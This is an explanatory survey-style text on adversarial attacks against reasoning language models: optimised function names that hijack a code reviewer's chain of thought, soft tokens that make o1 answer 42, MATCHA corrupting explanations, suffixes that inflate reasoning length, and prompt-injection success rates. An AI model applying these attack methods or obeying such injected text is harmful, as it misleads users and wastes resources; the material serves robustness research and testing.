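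The original objective adds up this loss over every instruction a user might give and every beginning the model might write. No one can list them all, so Li and colleagues relaxed the objective in four steps, which they number from IV, the hardest, to I, the easiest:

| Objective | Instructions | Chain beginnings | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | all | all | same as in the chain |
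| IV | 25 | 25 | same as in the chain |
| III | 1 | 25 | same as in the chain |
| II | 1 | 1 | same as in the chain |
| I | 1 | 1 | fixed, may differ |

Even the original objective differs from the sum over chains. It gives every beginning equal weight, however unlikely the model is to write it, and assumes that the model copies the name. It also keeps the beginnings fixed, although the name is part of the prompt and changing it can change how the chain begins. As the search changes the name, the recorded beginnings, like any other recorded chain, can stop matching what the model would write.

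Objective I needs only ordinary GCG, because the code and the beginning of the chain are fixed and the attack optimises the copied name as a suffix. The other objectives require both copies of the name to stay identical, so Li and colleagues extended GCG to change several positions together. Each trial swap replaces a token in the code and the matching token in the chain. Under the first-order estimate that HotFlip and GCG use, a swap's predicted effect is the sum of the effects at the two positions, so a token that works well in the chain but badly in the code can rank low.

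### Results on one 35-line contract

Li and colleagues tested the attack on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The code was a 35-line smart contract, a program that handles payments on a blockchain, and it had no vulnerability. They replaced the name of its function "Deposit" with the name under optimisation and tried to produce five different effects:

| Intended effect | Text wanted after the name | Objective I | Objective II |
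|---|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition | "LOOP" five times | succeeded | succeeded |
| Output breaks off | marker that ends the output | succeeded | failed |
| Needless refusal | "I'm sorry" | succeeded | succeeded |
| Reasoning breaks off | marker that ends the chain | succeeded | failed |
| Wrong assessment | "This is a vulnerable function." | succeeded | succeeded |

The name in the code differs from the name in the chain, so the successes under objective I show only that some string has the intended effect once it is in the chain, not that the model would put it there.

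Objective II comes closer to a usable attack, because the model could copy the optimised name from the code. One case took about six hours on a data-centre processor. Li and colleagues attribute the long running time to the tokens between the two copies of the name. Under objective I, nothing before the last name changes, so the program could compute that part once and reuse it, but under objective II each swap in the code changes the internal states of all the tokens that follow. Both failures involved an end marker. Perhaps such a marker is so unlikely in the middle of a sentence that the search needed more freedom than it has when the same name must appear in both places.

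Li and colleagues did not run the two harder objectives, because they estimated that objective III would take 80 days and objective IV more than 8,000, or about 22 years. They planned to use Zou and colleagues' procedure for optimising one string over many prompts, which adds prompts one at a time. If the work at each stage is proportional to the number of prompts included so far, 25 prompts take 1 + 2 + … + 25 = 325 times as long as one. At six hours for one prompt, that makes 81 days, close to their estimate for objective III. Objective IV has 625 combinations of instruction and beginning. The 25 beginnings are a tiny sample of the chains a model might write, so even 22 years of computing would cover very little of the original sum.

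The published examples also leave it unclear what the optimised names do. In the example of a wrong assessment, under objective I, the name began with "Topology", and the model wrote that the function detects cycles in a network topology and called this a security risk. The attack had not optimised for this exact sentence, and the model seems to have used the ordinary meaning of the word. The name for endless repetition, as printed, contains spaces, which the contract's programming language does not allow in a function name, so a developer's software would reject the code before a security review.

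A false sentence in the chain also doesn't guarantee a false verdict. A reasoning model may write that a function is vulnerable, then check the code again and retract that. Similarly, the models that Dinh Ho and colleagues attacked sometimes gave the target answer and then argued against it. Li and colleagues leave open how often their attack changes the outcome of real tasks, and whether names optimised on one model would work on another.

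### Why a failed gradient attack does not prove robustness

The two failures and the long time estimates show that this search is hard, but not that the code reviewer would resist a harmful name that an attacker found in some other way. The search may have failed only because the gradient was uninformative, a problem called gradient masking.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies classifiers that read marks on ballots. After training, they often gave one label a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Rounding then made the gradient zero, which gave a standard attack no direction for its changes. Modifying the loss function made the attack work again without changing the classifiers. The same problem can occur at the end of a chain of thought. After writing "so this function is safe", a model might give "not vulnerable" a probability of 0.99999999. In 32-bit arithmetic this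 rounds to 1, so the computed gradient of the loss is zero for every possible edit to the code.

Researchers have mistaken masking for security before. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples, all accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) groups the defences that cause masking by their effect on the gradient: some include a step with no derivative, some add randomness, and some run a network repeatedly on its own output, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. A reasoning model has all of these properties, though nobody added them as a defence. It samples its words, writes different chains on different runs, and runs on its own output a thousand times or more before it answers.

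One way to detect masking is to compare attacks with and without gradients. An attacker with the gradient has more information and should normally do better. *PDPGD* (2021) explains that if a model holds up better against white-box attacks than against black-box ones, its gradients are probably misleading. For the code reviewer, a tester could collect 200 plausible function names and run the model 100 times with each. This requires no gradient and takes 20,000 chains, fewer than half as many as one GCG step with sampled chains. If some of these names change the verdict more often than names from a gradient search, the failure of the gradient search is weak evidence that the model is robust.

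A tester can also take the gradient from a different model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, sent images to a commercial classifier, trained a substitute on the labels it returned and used the substitute's gradient to craft adversarial images. The commercial classifier mislabelled 84.24 per cent of them. The method also got past defences that make gradient attacks harder, because the substitute does not contain the defence. A tester could train an ordinary classifier to predict the code reviewer's verdicts directly from the code. This classifier would have a usable gradient, but it may not share the reasoning model's weaknesses.

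Rando and colleagues give another reason for caution with language models. In image classification, white-box optimisation used to find the strongest attacks, so its failure was evidence that a model was robust. Against language models, attacks written by hand still work better than automated search, which Rando and colleagues describe as close to random. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of robustness even for a model that answers directly, and weaker still for one that writes a chain of thought first.

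The study of the copy-guided attack also includes an attack of this kind that needed no optimisation. Li and colleagues named the contract's function with the word "LOOP" repeated several times. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a larger model than the one in the main experiment, copied the name into its chain of thought, it kept writing "LOOP" until it reached the output limit. This happened whether the instruction was to find vulnerabilities, summarise the code or repair it.

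## Optimising against a recorded chain: soft tokens on o1 and the MATCHA test

The copy-guided attack fixed the beginning of a chain of thought and optimised what came next. Another adaptation records a whole chain, puts a wrong answer after it and treats the result as one long target string. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried this on OpenAI's o1 reasoning models in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. OpenAI keeps the models' weights private, but the researchers worked with the company and had access to them.

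### Soft tokens on arithmetic problems

Each prompt told the model to ignore any text between two tags and then posed a problem after the closing tag. The attacker controlled only the text between the tags, so a model that followed its instructions would solve the problem as if that text were absent. The problems were additions and multiplications of two-digit numbers, and competition problems from the MATH dataset. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For 74 + 98, these wrong answers are 42, 173 and 1,204.

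Between the tags, the researchers placed soft tokens, which are embedding vectors that need not match any real token. Gradient descent can move such vectors freely, so the attack needs no swaps or shortlists, and the sampled chain is the only obstacle left. The attack has four steps:

1. Divide the problems into a training set and a test set.
2. Run the model on the training problems at several levels of reasoning effort and record its chains.
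3. Adjust the soft tokens to make each recorded chain, followed by the wrong answer, more probable.
4. Insert the finished soft tokens into the test problems, let the model write its own chains and count the wrong answers.

If $s$ is the soft tokens, $c$ the chain recorded on problem $x$, and $\tilde y$ the wrong answer for that problem, the loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{(x,c)} \big[\ln p(c \mid x, s) + \ln p(\tilde y \mid x, s, c)\big]$$

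The chain is fixed, so the program can backpropagate from every token to $s$, as GCG does with a target string.

The true probability of the wrong answer is a sum over all chains, and this loss is the negative logarithm of one term in that sum, the term for the recorded chain. Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the true probability, but the bound is extremely loose. If the model gives each token of a 500-token chain a probability of 0.9, the whole chain has a probability of about $10^{-23}$.

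The second part of the loss covers the answer term of the gradient, measured along the recorded chains. The first part mostly stops the soft tokens from disturbing the reasoning. Suppose the soft tokens raise the probability of the wrong answer from 0.001 to 0.9, which lowers the loss by 6.8, but also make each of the 500 chain tokens 2 per cent less likely, which raises it by 10.1. The loss then rises by 3.3 overall. The attack therefore favours vectors that barely change the reasoning except for its last line. It largely omits the chain term, which would reward soft tokens for leading the model into faulty reasoning.

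In one published run, the model had to find the smallest positive integer $b$ for which $x^2 + bx + 2008$ factors into two binomials with integer coefficients. It listed the factor pairs of 2008, found that $b$ is 259, noted that it should ignore the text between the tags, confirmed 259 and then answered 42.

This run was on a test problem, so the soft token worked after a chain that the optimisation had never used. Recorded chains normally stop matching what the model would write as the attacker changes the prompt, but the first part of this loss penalises changes that would cause a mismatch. The other two goals require more than a fixed reply. For example, to produce the correct answer plus one on new problems, a vector has to make the model use its own result.

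### Norms, caps and longer reasoning

When the soft tokens were unrestricted, adding more of them soon brought the success rate close to 100 per cent. Their norms, or vector lengths, grew to more than 1,000 times those of ordinary embeddings. Each transformer layer typically adds a vector of moderate size to its input, so a huge vector would pass through almost unchanged and give the optimiser direct influence on every layer, which may explain why large norms help.

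Zaremba and colleagues therefore also tested capped soft tokens, which they shrank to the average norm of a real embedding every few steps. More reasoning lowered the success rate in nearly all of the soft-token tests. The model was most vulnerable when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. But when the task was multiplication and the goal was the correct answer plus one, attacks with enough capped tokens still worked well at the highest reasoning effort tested.

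Capped tokens also seem to disturb the chain more. In one run, the model repeatedly tried to read the text between the tags and reported a different string each time. It then answered 86 × 72 correctly, so the attack failed.

Part of the benefit of longer reasoning could come from a weakness of this attack. A longer chain adds more terms to the loss and gives the model more chances to depart from what the attacker recorded. Soft tokens optimised for faulty reasoning might do better. But this weakness can't explain the whole benefit, because longer reasoning also helped against attacks that use no gradient. In one of these, the attacker filled the space between the tags with worked examples that ended in the wrong kind of answer. For any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

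The researchers call soft tokens an unrealistic attack because users of a model's normal interface can submit only text. They suggest the results may give an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. That makes sense for unrestricted soft tokens, but they warn that the cap makes optimisation harder, so a stronger capped attack may exist. One capped token they examined was still far from every real token's embedding, and replacing it with the nearest real token would probably lose much of its effect.

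They also say that to respond safely under attack, a model must separate instructions from data, have rules that settle what is allowed, know those rules, and apply them to unfamiliar inputs. More reasoning helps only with applying the rules, and their prompts made the rule as clear as possible.

### Does reasoning make models more robust?

Zaremba and colleagues found exceptions themselves. Forty people trying to make o1-preview break its content rules needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest reasoning effort and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed. An automated attacker that rephrased forbidden requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level. The researchers attribute the attacker's success to vague rules, since some of the rephrased requests were arguably acceptable.

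At every effort setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often among the longest 5 per cent of chains than among those near the median length. Some of these long chains were unproductive loops, so a setting that helps on average can still fail on individual prompts.

*Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) compared three reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 35 kinds of prepared attack prompt. The attacks succeeded 42.51 per cent of the time on the reasoning models and 45.53 per cent on the ordinary ones. The difference is small, and the pairs were not closely matched. For example, the study paired QwQ-32B with a coding model, and a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 70-billion-parameter ordinary one.

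The average also hides large differences between attacks. Prompts that tried to make the models output malicious web scripts succeeded 4.4 per cent of the time on reasoning models, against 33.1 per cent on their non-reasoning counterparts. Reasoning models did worse on an adversarial suffix, the type of attack closest to GCG, which succeeded 29.9 per cent of the time against 7.7. The suffix result comes from a single kind of prompt and varies across the three pairs of models. The reasoning model had the higher rate in the DeepSeek pair (47.4 per cent against 0) and the Qwen pair (42.3 against 0), but the lower rate in the Llama pair (0 against 23.1). Krishna and colleagues used ready-made prompts, so optimising a new suffix for each model might produce a different ranking.

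A cleaner comparison varies the length of reasoning within one model. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* Their program ended any chain that reached the limit and asked for the final answer, and it added "Wait" if the model stopped early, to make it continue. In one test, they hid an unrelated instruction in the data the model was processing and told the model in the prompt not to follow such instructions. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35 per cent of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and 75 per cent with 16,000. Longer reasoning made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70 per cent of them at every length.

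The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues checked the chains instead of the final answers. If each token has a probability $p$ of being one the attacker wants, a visible chain of $L$ tokens contains at least one of them with probability $1-(1-p)^L$. When $p$ is one in 10,000, this is 1 per cent for 100 tokens and 80 per cent for 16,000. In the hidden-instruction test, the share of clean chains from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from about 90 per cent to below 20. Wu and colleagues point out that this matters little if the attacker only wants to change the final answer, but more if the chain can leak a secret or call other software. When models could make simulated software calls while reasoning, the share of Phi-4-reasoning runs without an unsafe call fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as the token limit rose from 100 to 8,000.

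### When the attack damages what the model has to read

Attacks on images give different results. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46 per cent of a set of altered pictures, and still misclassified 39 per cent at the highest reasoning effort shown. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes that extra computation helps only if the model can still make sense of the altered input, which depends on how closely that input resembles its training data. In the paper's example, an ordinary model shown a picture of a weevil wrote that the insect's characteristic snout was absent and then answered incorrectly. After adversarial training of its image encoder, the model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning.

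They tested the idea with a gradient attack that changed pixels until the model misnamed a property of an object, such as its shape. They lengthened the prompt, rather than the chain of thought, by adding a correct written description and an instruction to trust it over the image. For the model with the most adversarial training, the attacker needed an average of 25.4 steps without the description and 63.2 when it was repeated five times. The average rose from 6.7 to 9.2 for a model with light adversarial training, and from 6.2 to 7.4 for one with none.

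They also compared answers with and without a chain of thought on 200 altered pictures. The chain raised accuracy by 11 points for the model with the most adversarial training, 9.5 for the one with a little and 6.5 for the one with none. Only the first two gains were statistically significant by the researchers' test, but with 200 pictures the three are too close together to establish a trend.

McDonald and colleagues write that the benefit of reasoning fades under gradient-based attacks, but reasoning usually helped against the capped soft tokens, which were also a gradient-based attack. Where the attack was placed may explain the difference. The soft tokens were in a passage that the model was supposed to ignore, and the arithmetic problem after it was intact, so a model that kept checking could always find the right answer. Altering a picture damages the evidence itself. A misspelt news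 item falls in between, since the model has to read the altered words but can often work out what they meant. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will, since random typos affected GPT-5.4 more in its thinking mode.

### Results from 2026

Newer models have not settled the matter. Anthropic published relevant tests in February 2026 in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Opus 4.6. The attackers hid instructions in material that the model would encounter while coding, operating a computer or browsing the web, and they adapted these instructions to the models. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, first with standard thinking and then with extended thinking:

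| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6 → 18.3 | 19.0 → 41.8 | 16.2 → 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.7 → 0.3 | 35.4 → 28.0 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 20.0 → 17.8 | 0.5 → 0.3 |

Extended thinking helped in five of the nine cases and hurt in three. It did the most harm when Sonnet 4.5 was using a computer, where it more than doubled the attack success rate. With 200 attempts, though, the attacker succeeded on 92.9 per cent of the goals in that setting with either standard or extended thinking. The choice of model generally mattered more than the amount of thinking. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives attack success rates for computer use of 0.39 per cent with standard thinking and 0.43 per cent with extended. HackerNoon reports that extended thinking also raised the rate for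 Opus 4.6 from 14.8 to 21.7 per cent on one benchmark of hidden instructions.

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) put pressure on nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation, with similarly mixed results. Most were significantly more consistent than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions still worked on all nine. A defence based on the model's confidence also failed, because long reasoning made the models overconfident.

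Reasoning helps a great deal when a model has to infer that a request is harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) spread the parts of a harmful request across a context of 16,000 tokens. The share of safe responses from gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, rose from 7 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 at medium and 76 at high. Its failures to recognise the harmful aim fell from 72.7 to 13.0 per cent over the same range.

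A plainly harmful request needs no such inference, which may be why Wu and colleagues saw no gain there. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) examined when four open reasoning models settle on refusing or complying. They trained a simple linear classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the chain. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked the pair correctly 84 to 95 per cent of the time. The first token itself predicted almost nothing. Switching thinking on left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. When it changed outcomes, it made a model either refuse more or comply more, without improving its handling of both harmful and harmless requests.

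### MATCHA: keeping the answer and breaking the reasoning

If a model settles on an outcome that early, its written reasoning may only justify a decision it has already made. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) investigate this possibility in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* with MATCHA (Misaligned Answer and Thought Chain). They try to make the chain wrong while keeping the answer correct, whereas the soft-token attack on o1 kept the chain and changed the answer.

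The model first sees six or eight worked examples, then a question. It must give its answer immediately and explain it afterwards. If the answer is correct, MATCHA records the answer and the explanation, inserts random tokens into the question and uses gradients to choose better ones. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = \mathcal{L}_c - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_a$$

$\mathcal{L}_c$ is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions with the altered question and its original predictions, measured over the explanation. A higher value means the predictions differ more. $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the same quantity for the text up to and including the answer. The weight $\lambda$ is the length of the explanation divided by the length of everything before it. MATCHA selects tokens to raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}}$, with the aim of changing the explanation while keeping the answer the same.

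The objective rewards any change to the explanation, including a correct one in different words. Jiang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5-turbo compare the new explanation with the original and decide whether it was wrong. The full procedure for one question is:

1. Insert random tokens at random positions until they amount to a fifth of the question's length.
2. Run the model. Stop if the answer is now wrong, or if it is correct and the judge finds the explanation wrong.
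3. Otherwise, compute the gradient for the inserted tokens, pick the positions that matter most and find the top-ranked replacement for each.
4. Make a replacement only if a second language model finds that the question keeps its meaning.
5. Run the model again and repeat from step 3, up to five times.

In one successful attack, the question gave Tom 9 yellow balloons and Sara 8, with stray tokens such as "Dx" scattered through the text. The DeepSeek model correctly answered 17. It then generated an explanation in which Tom has 19 balloons and the total is 27, followed by text doubting that explanation.

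Jiang and colleagues tested five models with seven or eight billion parameters, of which only the DeepSeek model is a reasoning model. The questions came from SingleEq (one-step arithmetic), GSM8K (multi-step arithmetic) and StrategyQA (common sense). The table shows what happened to the questions that each model had originally answered correctly, as percentages averaged over the three sets:

| Model | Answer correct, explanation wrong | Both correct | Answer wrong |
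|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7 | 56.1 | 30.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9 | 46.0 | 42.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 11.3 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.7 | 54.1 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |

Only the first column counts as success. For every model, the altered question spoiled the answer much more often than it spoiled the explanation alone, even though the objective penalises changes to the answer. The penalty may be too weak, since the worked examples lengthen the text before the explanation, which makes $\lambda$ small.

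A second version of MATCHA leaves the tokens in place and shifts the question's embeddings by 0.5 to 3 per cent, too little to turn them into other tokens. Its average success rates ranged from 5.8 to 15.2 per cent, and the highest single rate was 33.1 per cent, for the DeepSeek model on StrategyQA. As with soft tokens, an outside user can't type these shifts in.

### How much the gradient contributes

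Much of MATCHA's success comes from its random first step. Llama originally answered only about 212 GSM8K questions correctly. Inserting random tokens without optimisation succeeded on 10.0 per cent of these, and the full method succeeded on 14.7 per cent, so the gradient accounts for roughly ten extra successes. GCG reached 12.7 per cent with the same objective, but its results varied too much between runs to show that MATCHA is better.

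The published formulas may also contain a sign error. They rank tokens by the gradient of $-\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}}$ and choose the replacement with the highest value. By HotFlip's estimate, that replacement would lower the objective that MATCHA is meant to raise. The embedding version has the correct, opposite sign. This could be a misprint, but if the code has the same error, it would help explain why the gradient adds so little.

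The judge's verdicts are also doubtful, because human annotators agreed with them only about 80 per cent of the time. Llama's answer stayed correct on 53.7 per cent of the GSM8K questions. If the judge wrongly rejected a fifth of the sound explanations for those answers, the measured success rate would be 10.7 per cent even if the attack had made no explanation worse. The judge may also err in the other direction, but its errors could still account for a large part of the reported rate. The comparison also lacks a row for unaltered questions, which would show how often these models give a correct answer with a faulty explanation when there is no attack.

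Human annotators also checked 50 altered questions from each set and found that 88 to 98 per cent kept their meaning. However, some of the published successful attacks seem to have changed the meaning of the question. One inserted a word into the number 48, giving "4 preferred8 doughnuts", and the model's explanation then used 4 instead of 48, which is a reasonable misreading of the altered text.

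Jiang and colleagues also submitted the successful questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They chart the transfer rates and call them "non-trivial". Common-sense questions transferred well to GPT-3.5-turbo but much less to GPT-4o. The arithmetic questions that had worked on Qwen transferred especially well to GPT-4o. But Qwen's low success rates imply there were only about nine of these from SingleEq and 13 from GSM8K, so the result could easily be chance.

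### Does the answer depend on the written chain?

In Jiang and colleagues' test, the model gives its answer before its explanation, so the answer can't depend on the explanation. They chose this order deliberately, so that a damaged explanation could not spoil the answer. They interpret their results as evidence that correct answers and the reasoning behind them are only loosely connected, but the test shows only that a model can justify a correct answer badly. This is a useful warning for anyone who reads such explanations, though a reasoning model might still rely on a faulty chain written before its answer, which the test did not examine.

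Their accuracy figures suggest that the chain does matter for multi-step problems. When the models had to answer first, they solved 9.9 to 24.8 per cent of the GSM8K questions, far fewer than models of this size usually solve when they write out the working first. On SingleEq, where one step is enough, they solved 71 to 85 per cent.

The written chain seems to matter less for refusals. Ri and colleagues cut chains off at different points and sampled several final responses from each truncated chain. After the first fifth of a chain, the responses nearly always agreed. Later text often appeared to reverse the decision, but in about 74 per cent of these cases at least 95 per cent of the sampled responses already had the same outcome.

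The gradient would also become useful again if the model decided early. If a simple classifier could predict the code reviewer's verdict from the model's internal state before the chain begins, a tester could differentiate that prediction with respect to the code without sampling any tokens. Ri and colleagues trained their classifier to predict refusals, and a verdict that takes several steps of analysis may be much harder to predict. Such a gradient also would not account for edits that work by changing the analysis.

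## Attacks that prolong reasoning: optimised suffixes and a single embedding

An attacker can target the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought directly, because length is a property of the chain itself. To get a wrong verdict, the attacker has to find out which chains lead to it. The attacker knows in advance that a word such as "Wait" tends to prolong the reasoning and that an end marker stops it. One forward pass gives the probability of both at every point in a recorded chain, and the attacker can differentiate these probabilities with respect to the prompt. To check whether the attack worked, the attacker only has to count the tokens.

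Reasoning models already tend to write too much. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that they may produce long and repetitive reasoning even for 2 + 3. The extra tokens use time and energy even if the answer is right.

A moderate drop in the probability of stopping can greatly lengthen a chain of reasoning. Suppose a model that has found its answer ends the chain with probability $q$. Otherwise it writes another 100 tokens of checking, and the same choice repeats. On average it writes $100(1-q)/q$ extra tokens, which is 25 tokens if $q$ is 0.8, 400 if it is 0.2 and 4,900 if it is 0.02. But the attacker can lower $q$ only along a recorded chain, and has to hope that it is also lower in the chains the model writes afterwards.

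### A long target and three losses

Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, added ten tokens to the end of a maths problem to make a model reason for longer while still answering correctly. They chose the tokens with GCG, using a long target output.

Sampling several outputs and keeping the longest often gave targets that were too short, and asking the model to think step by step did not reliably lengthen them. Si and colleagues therefore used DSPy, a program that repeatedly rewrites an instruction to improve a chosen score, with output length as the score. Using ten problems, DSPy produced an instruction to examine every aspect of the problem, consider objections and not rush to a conclusion. Outputs averaged 1,247 tokens with this instruction and at most 805 without it. The researchers cut the targets off at 3,000 tokens.

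Unlike in the attack on o1, the model wrote the target in response to a different prompt, which contained the long instruction. The ten added tokens have to produce the same effect without that instruction.

The attack minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The priority cross-entropy loss raises the probability of the target, but only counts the 1 per cent of its tokens that depend most on the question. If $x$ is the question and $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$, the dependence is

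$$S_t = \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Suppose the word "the" in the target has a probability of 0.90 with the question and 0.85 without it, which gives a score of 0.06. A number from the question might have a probability of 0.60 with the question and 0.003 without it, which gives a score of 5.3. In a target of 1,000 tokens, only the ten with the highest scores count. The published formula reverses the two terms, which would select the tokens whose probability the question raises least, but the accompanying text describes the version given here.

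The excessive reasoning loss favours words that open new lines of thought. Si and colleagues collected the tokens that occurred most often in the first two positions of sentences in the long outputs, and kept the top five as a set $T$. Frequent ones included "Wait", "Alternatively", "Maybe" and "Hmm". If $s$ is the suffix, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ER}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \sum_{v \in T} \ln p(v \mid x, s, y_{<t})$$

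The sum runs over every position in the target, including the middle of sentences, where "Wait" would rarely make sense.

The delayed termination loss adds the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning chain to that of the marker that ends the whole reply, and averages the sum over all positions. The researchers can't predict where the model will stop, so they penalise both markers at every position. The excessive reasoning loss has a weight of 50, and the other two losses each have a weight of 1.

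### Results on 50 problems per dataset

Si and colleagues attacked two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its large reasoning model R1. One is based on Llama and has 8 billion parameters, and the other is based on Qwen and has 7 billion. The researchers took 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from Orca-Math, another set of school-level word problems. They ran GCG on each problem for 1,000 steps with 64 candidates per step, or 64,000 forward passes per suffix.

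The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy before and after the attack. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

| Model and problems | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 574 → 1,914 | 476 → 1,437 | 70% → 92% | 75% → 90% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 169 → 1,531 | 176 → 1,479 | 82% → 88% | 85% → 91% |
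| Llama, Orca-Math | 344 → 1,575 | 402 → 1,425 | 82% → 80% | 80% → 87% |
| Qwen, Orca-Math | 379 → 1,459 | 293 → 1,238 | 86% → 88% | 87% → 87% |

The increase for Qwen on GSM8K was ninefold largely because its reasoning was short to begin with, at 169 tokens. The final answers became shorter as the reasoning grew, so the whole output grew only by a factor of 3.6, from 479 to 1,724 tokens. For Llama on the same problems, output and time per problem both grew by a factor of 2.5, with time rising from 22 to 55 seconds. Energy use rose from 4,712 to 12,827 joules.

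Ten random tokens had little effect on GSM8K, where Llama's reasoning fell to 496 tokens and Qwen's to 167. But they raised Qwen's reasoning on Orca-Math to 532 tokens, so part of the increase on that dataset may not require optimisation. CatAttack, a ready-made irrelevant sentence about cats, raised Llama's reasoning on GSM8K to only 668 tokens.

The models lengthened their chains by writing more sentences, without making them longer. Llama's average rose from 31 sentences to 88 and Qwen's from 7 to 74. This shows that the models did not just extend a single thought, but the counts don't separate new ideas from repeated checks.

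Fifty problems are enough to detect a large, consistent increase in length but too few for fine comparisons of accuracy, since each problem counts for two percentage points and each greedy accuracy figure has a standard error of about four to six points. Llama's rise from 70 to 92 per cent (from 35 to 46 problems solved) is more than chance would normally produce. But it is the largest of four greedy comparisons, and in the other three the number of correct answers changed by at most three. Random tokens also raised Llama's score, from 35 to 38 correct answers. Si and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may improve problem-solving, which is plausible for a model that would otherwise stop too early. The results support the more modest conclusion that the attack did not noticeably damage the answers, so a test that checks only whether answers are correct would miss it.

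### Which parts of the attack matter

A plain target string works poorly at this length. When Si and colleagues used only the cross-entropy loss and counted every token of the target, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K grew from 574 to 660 tokens. Counting only the top 1 per cent of tokens raised it to 1,100. They attribute the difference to the many tokens, such as "the", that the model can predict from the preceding text, so training on them is wasted effort.

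As in the attack on o1, counting the whole chain also penalises anything that makes the chain less likely. Ignoring 99 per cent of the target removes most of this penalty, but it is less clear why the remaining 1 per cent of tokens should lengthen the reasoning. They are presumably often names and numbers from the question, which the model could predict without a suffix.

Si and colleagues also tested combinations of the losses on Llama and GSM8K:

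| Losses used | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Priority cross-entropy | 1,100 | 1,104 |
| The same, plus excessive reasoning | 1,169 | 1,095 |
| The same, plus delayed termination | 1,447 | 1,184 |
| All three | 1,914 | 1,437 |

The full combination of losses worked best, but the published formulas don't easily explain why. If each of the five favoured words becomes 1 per cent more likely at every position, the weighted excessive reasoning loss falls by 2.5. The delayed termination loss is an average of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1. In the full sum, it should therefore matter only when candidates score almost equally on the favoured words. Yet adding it increased reasoning under greedy decoding from 1,169 to 1,914 tokens. The code may scale the losses differently from the formulas.

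The choice of target mattered less than the effort put into it would suggest. Under greedy decoding, targets written without any extra instruction led to 1,695 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,914 for DSPy's instruction and 1,060 for the ordinary step-by-step prompt. With sampling, Si and colleagues report 1,501 tokens for DSPy's targets in this comparison but 1,437 in their main results, for what appears to be the same setting, so differences of about 60 tokens mean little.

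### Transfer and a later test

The researchers next tried the GSM8K suffixes on four larger models without optimising them again. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens without a suffix and the change after adding one:

| Model | No suffix | Suffixes from Llama | Suffixes from Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 204 | +224 | +386 |
| o3-mini | 247 | +199 | +398 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,071 | −74 | +224 |
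| QwQ-32B | 1,912 | −151 | +577 |

Accuracy changed by at most four points. Si and colleagues think suffixes transfer better between models with the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, and they report that Qwen shares its tokeniser with DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. But both sets of suffixes also lengthened the reasoning of OpenAI's two models, which have their own tokeniser. The comparison also lacks random suffixes, which would show how much any added text lengthens these models' reasoning.

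Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, found the attack much weaker when they ran it with the same suffix length and number of steps on 100 GSM8K problems. The distilled Qwen model's output grew from 424 to 546 tokens, while Si and colleagues had measured growth from 484 to 1,696 with the same sampling settings. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 94.2 per cent instead of rising. The attack worked better on QwQ-32B, whose output on GSM8K grew from 991 to 2,748 tokens, but it had no clear effect on that model's output on harder competition problems.

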